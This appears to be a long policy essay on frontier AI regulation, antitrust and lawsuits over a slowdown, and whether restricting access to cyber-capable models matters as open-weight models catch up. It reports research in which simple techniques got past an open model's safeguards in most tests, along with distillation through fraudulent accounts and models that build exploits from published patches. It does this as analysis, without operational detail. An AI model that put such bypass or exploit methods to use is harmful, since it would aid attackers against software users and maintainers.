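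Mehta's solution is modeled on bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital when their lending is riskier. A regulator would estimate a model's potential for damage by multiplying its training compute by scores from zero to one for its autonomy and its reach into other systems. As the result rose, the company would have to add safeguards, such as more testing or tighter isolation. The reach score would have a minimum, so that a powerful model wouldn't be rated harmless just because it was in a sandbox. This would put gradual pressure on a company before anyone had to order a halt, but the scores would be rough estimates, and the company would supply much of the data.

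Even perfect inspection in one country would not stop developers in another. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow itself down but not the others, and the same is true of countries. As a precedent for cooperation between rivals, they cite the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other inspect missile sites. Inspectors can count chips, somewhat as they can count missiles, but counting does not work for model weights because anyone who has the file can copy it. Inspectors might also learn trade secrets that would help their own country's developers.

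The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards cooperation that Amodei welcomed. The hotline might help one government warn the other about an accident, but it would not let either inspect a training run.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation to protect itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He also said the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

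Amodei's plan would exempt most of those businesses, because it applies only near the frontier. But it would cover a start-up just as it became good enough to compete with Anthropic. A limit on training can also protect whichever company already has the best model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race. Unlike Sacks, he thinks the conflict of interest is a reason for people outside the industry to write the rules, not a reason to have none.

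Doubts about Anthropic's motives predate the essays. Scientific American reported in the summer that sceptics saw an earlier call for a pause as business strategy, because it came days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay, so investors apparently did not expect the plan to cost the company much. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide how the law should define the frontier, though it does not show that the risks are imaginary.

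The companies could try to agree on a slowdown without waiting for Congress, but the Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. A good purpose may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that an agreement among engineers not to bid against each other was lawful because competition would endanger public safety.

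In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competitors may generally lobby together for a new law, so endorsing Amodei's essay is probably safe. A private agreement on when to train the next model would be much riskier.

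Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies about government lawsuits, but private plaintiffs could still sue. A law that limited training directly would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

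Congress had passed no such law by December. The companies signed the "morally binding" White House accord on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the second essay also got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### A lawsuit and two international appeals

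On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

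If the nonprofits won, a judge could order the companies to stop, which would be a form of existence control. The order would bind only the defendants, so Chinese developers and other American ones could continue. The nonprofits also face serious legal obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law normally have to show that they lost money or property. And because no statute defines which training to forbid, the judge would have to decide.

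On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can't impose one. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States and China could each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

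The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is more specific but equally voluntary. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a company could keep every promise and still train any model it wanted. The signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

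## How far access controls hold when rivals and open models catch up

A limit on who may use one model does not stop other developers from training models like it. The limit mainly gives a government time, which is valuable only if people use it, for instance to fix software before attackers get equally good tools.

### How a restricted ability spreads

Another company may develop the same ability as a restricted model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and by late June a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Keeping Mythos from the public did little to slow OpenAI because it was working on its own models.

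A developer that has caught up may also publish its weights. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and announced the model on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic researchers then tested the model and found that it could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have found similar weaknesses in open models. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught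 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Anyone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model and could run it without the provider watching. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Mythos is harder to steal because Anthropic's partners use it over the internet and never receive the weights. The outsiders who reportedly reached Mythos through a contractor in April were able to use the model, which is less serious than obtaining a copy.

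A laboratory can also use distillation, training its own model on a stronger one's answers. In its 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without R1's answers.

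In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model's agentic abilities rivalled those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. Axios also reported that some researchers thought Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from those two models, but had not proved it.

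Limits on access work better against distillation than against independent development, because a laboratory can't collect answers from a model it can't reach. That protection mostly ends once the model is generally released. A company can still look for accounts that seem to be copying the model, but it has to find them among millions of ordinary customers.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and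 it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

Epoch AI found a longer lag for hacking, of 6-7 months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the nearest closed models were GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

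Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in July and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten at the simulated company network it had used for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and by almost seven on the network. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new and better-defended networks, and concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held since July.

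| Test | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Short hacking tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated company network, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Combined cyber benchmarks, October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
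| New simulated networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months between Mythos 5's release and Kimi's open weights | AISI |

Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag and Epoch AI's of six to seven months measure different things. Epoch AI tested only hacking, and it published its estimate before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. It also counted the lag up to mid-October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. On its release day, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind on hacking, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on general benchmarks when it was released.

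Epoch AI also counted Mythos Preview, which most people could not use, whereas Raschka counted only publicly available models. This explains little of the difference, because GPT-5.5, a public model released in the same month as Mythos Preview, also scored above GLM-5.3.

All of these lags depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the three-month figure may understate how far open models lag. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and an attacker might.

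The cyber figures are the better guide for rules triggered by hacking ability. The latest British result also suggests that developers may struggle to limit that ability, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training data.

### What a 30-day review adds

Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0, and an open developer working independently will publish an equally capable one on day 150. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can have exclusive access to the closed model for the first 30 days to review it. If it uses all 30 days, trusted partners then have the model for 120 days before anyone can download an equivalent, instead of the 150 they could have had without the review. The review gives the partners a fifth less time to prepare defenses and does not delay the open model.

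If the open developer is waiting to distil the closed model, however, each day's delay in the general release may delay the copy by up to a day, so a 30-day review could add up to 30 days to the lag. That would increase Raschka's 64 days by almost half, but a lag of six and a half months by only about 15%. Most open developers probably combine their own research with distillation, so the real gain would be between zero and 30 days.

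Officials can improve on this by giving partners access during the review, or by using the 30 days to make the company strengthen its safeguards. Stronger safeguards would make the closed model safer after release but would not affect the open one.

### How much defenders fix in that time

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced the best public data on whether a head start helps defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models, but far fewer have been fixed.

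Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws it reports to the maintainers of open-source software. In the 2 November version, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%

Glasswing had then been running for almost seven months, about as long as open models take to catch up in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI. By this count, maintainers had fixed about one in 23 reported flaws in that time.

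The true figure is probably better. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%. The dashboard includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic's report. Judging by the earlier count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), more than half of the reports in the ledger had been added since early September, so many maintainers had not had long to respond. Neither VulnCheck's count nor the dashboard includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products, where Glasswing may have done the most good. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it some interest in a harsh verdict.

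The dashboard also gives a rough idea of how fast maintainers work. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 97 patches as of 22 May. The total rose to 629 over the next 164 days, or about 3.2 patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would fix about 97 flaws during a 30-day head start and about 42 during the 13 days of GPT-5.6's limited preview. Fixing the remaining 4,458 flaws would take almost four years, even if nobody reported any more.

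The main constraint is having enough people to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. When Anthropic skips this review, maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to do it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says the curl project has assessed 25 of 34 recent reports from Anthropic. It rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

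AI may eventually speed up patching too, but it isn't reliable yet. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious vulnerabilities. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved.

Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers had first spent more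 than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, and the same approach failed against Google Chrome. Still, a head start that ends when the maintainer publishes a fix is too short, because users also need time to install it.

A month's head start is long enough for a large company to fix the worst flaws in software it controls and updates automatically. It helps a small open-source project, or a hospital that updates its machines twice a year, much less. Officials would probably achieve more by ranking the flaws by severity and paying people to check and fix them than by extending the restriction for a few weeks.

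Attackers may not need most of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. The early warning may have worked, or most of the flaws may have been unimportant, and we can't tell which from these numbers. Still, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical disclosures in October that people called "Black October", and cites a report that emergency responders were under strain.

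### Whether the June shutdown hurt defenders

The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and defenders lost both models at once. Attackers had other options, because Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 within days. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that it was no longer possible to limit powerful hacking tools to friendly users. Uren read a warning issued that week by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies agreed.

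Uren overstates how much had changed by June. In the British tests, GLM-5.2 was only about as good as closed models from November and February, well short of Mythos Preview. Defenders also kept Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which could both find the flaws described in the Amazon report that led to the order. For two and a half weeks, they lost only what Fable 5 could do beyond those models. By the end of the year, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone, a similar shutdown would leave attackers much better equipped.

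Supporters of restrictions can reply that the purpose of a staged release is to give selected defenders a model first, so the disadvantage to everyone left out is intended. That is a fair defence of Project Glasswing and GPT-5.6's limited launch, but not of the first two weeks of the June order, because Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5 along with everybody else. The restriction resembled a staged release only after 26 June, when Commerce exempted a list of organisations.

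The choice of defenders is also open to criticism. Z.ai argues, according to Baptista and Chen, that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not only the defenders that a few closed-model companies select. Z.ai was promoting its own product and had itself just given selected partners early access. But the patching figures give its argument some support, since many of the unfixed flaws are in software that small teams maintain.

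### Countries outside the United States

RUSI's Hurel expected countries excluded from American models to turn to their own or to Chinese open ones. Many plans for national AI exist, but most predate the restrictions. The European Commission announced funding for large AI computing centres in February 2025. Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million later that year, and in December 2025 the Japanese press reported plans for about ¥1 trillion of public support over five years. The June order came too late to have caused these plans, but it may have made them easier to defend.

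Some countries have gone beyond plans. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Swiss can keep using it whatever the US government decides. But it can't replace Mythos, and a country that wants to train a model closer to the frontier will probably need American-designed chips, which the US government also controls.

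Singapore's national programme and the Japanese company Abeja have both built on Alibaba's Qwen, which shows that countries friendly to the United States will rely on Chinese open models. Abeja used Qwen for a Japanese-language model in early 2025, more than a year before the June order, so its choice can be explained without fear of an American cut-off.

Price is a simpler explanation for much of the growth. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, told Axios in July that use of open models had surged over the previous quarter because the leading closed ones were "too expensive" (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). Open models were also cheaper in the British tests, where one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not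 get as far. Showing that restrictions drove customers away would require comparing foreign use of American models before and after June, and no such comparison seems to be public.

American open models give foreigners another choice. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier, about twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models over the summer and decided against one. A ban would have removed American competitors to the Chinese models without stopping anyone abroad from downloading the Chinese ones.

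### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. Until 1996 it treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, so Netscape made a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a version with weaker encryption for foreigners.

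A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many values, which makes that kind of search infeasible.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Foreign companies also wrote their own programs. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

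The controls also left Americans less safe. Many websites kept supporting the weak "export-grade" keys long after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers showed that an attack called FREAK could trick browsers into using them.

Open-weight models spread much as PGP did, and a rule against American copies of GLM-5.3 would not have affected the Chinese original.

PGP is a poor comparison for closed models. One programmer could write it from published mathematics, whereas a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and few organisations can attempt it. PGP also ran on its user's own computer, so no supplier could cut off access. Fable 5 runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company could shut it off everywhere. A hacking model also loses some of its value as defenders fix the flaws it can find, whereas an encryption program that was strong in 1999 could protect messages for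 decades. Delaying access to a hacking model by a few months can therefore be useful, even if the delay can't last.

That advantage shrinks once an open model is as capable as the closed one. Criminals can then use the open model, so restricting the closed one mostly affects customers who obey the law, as the 40-bit limit did.
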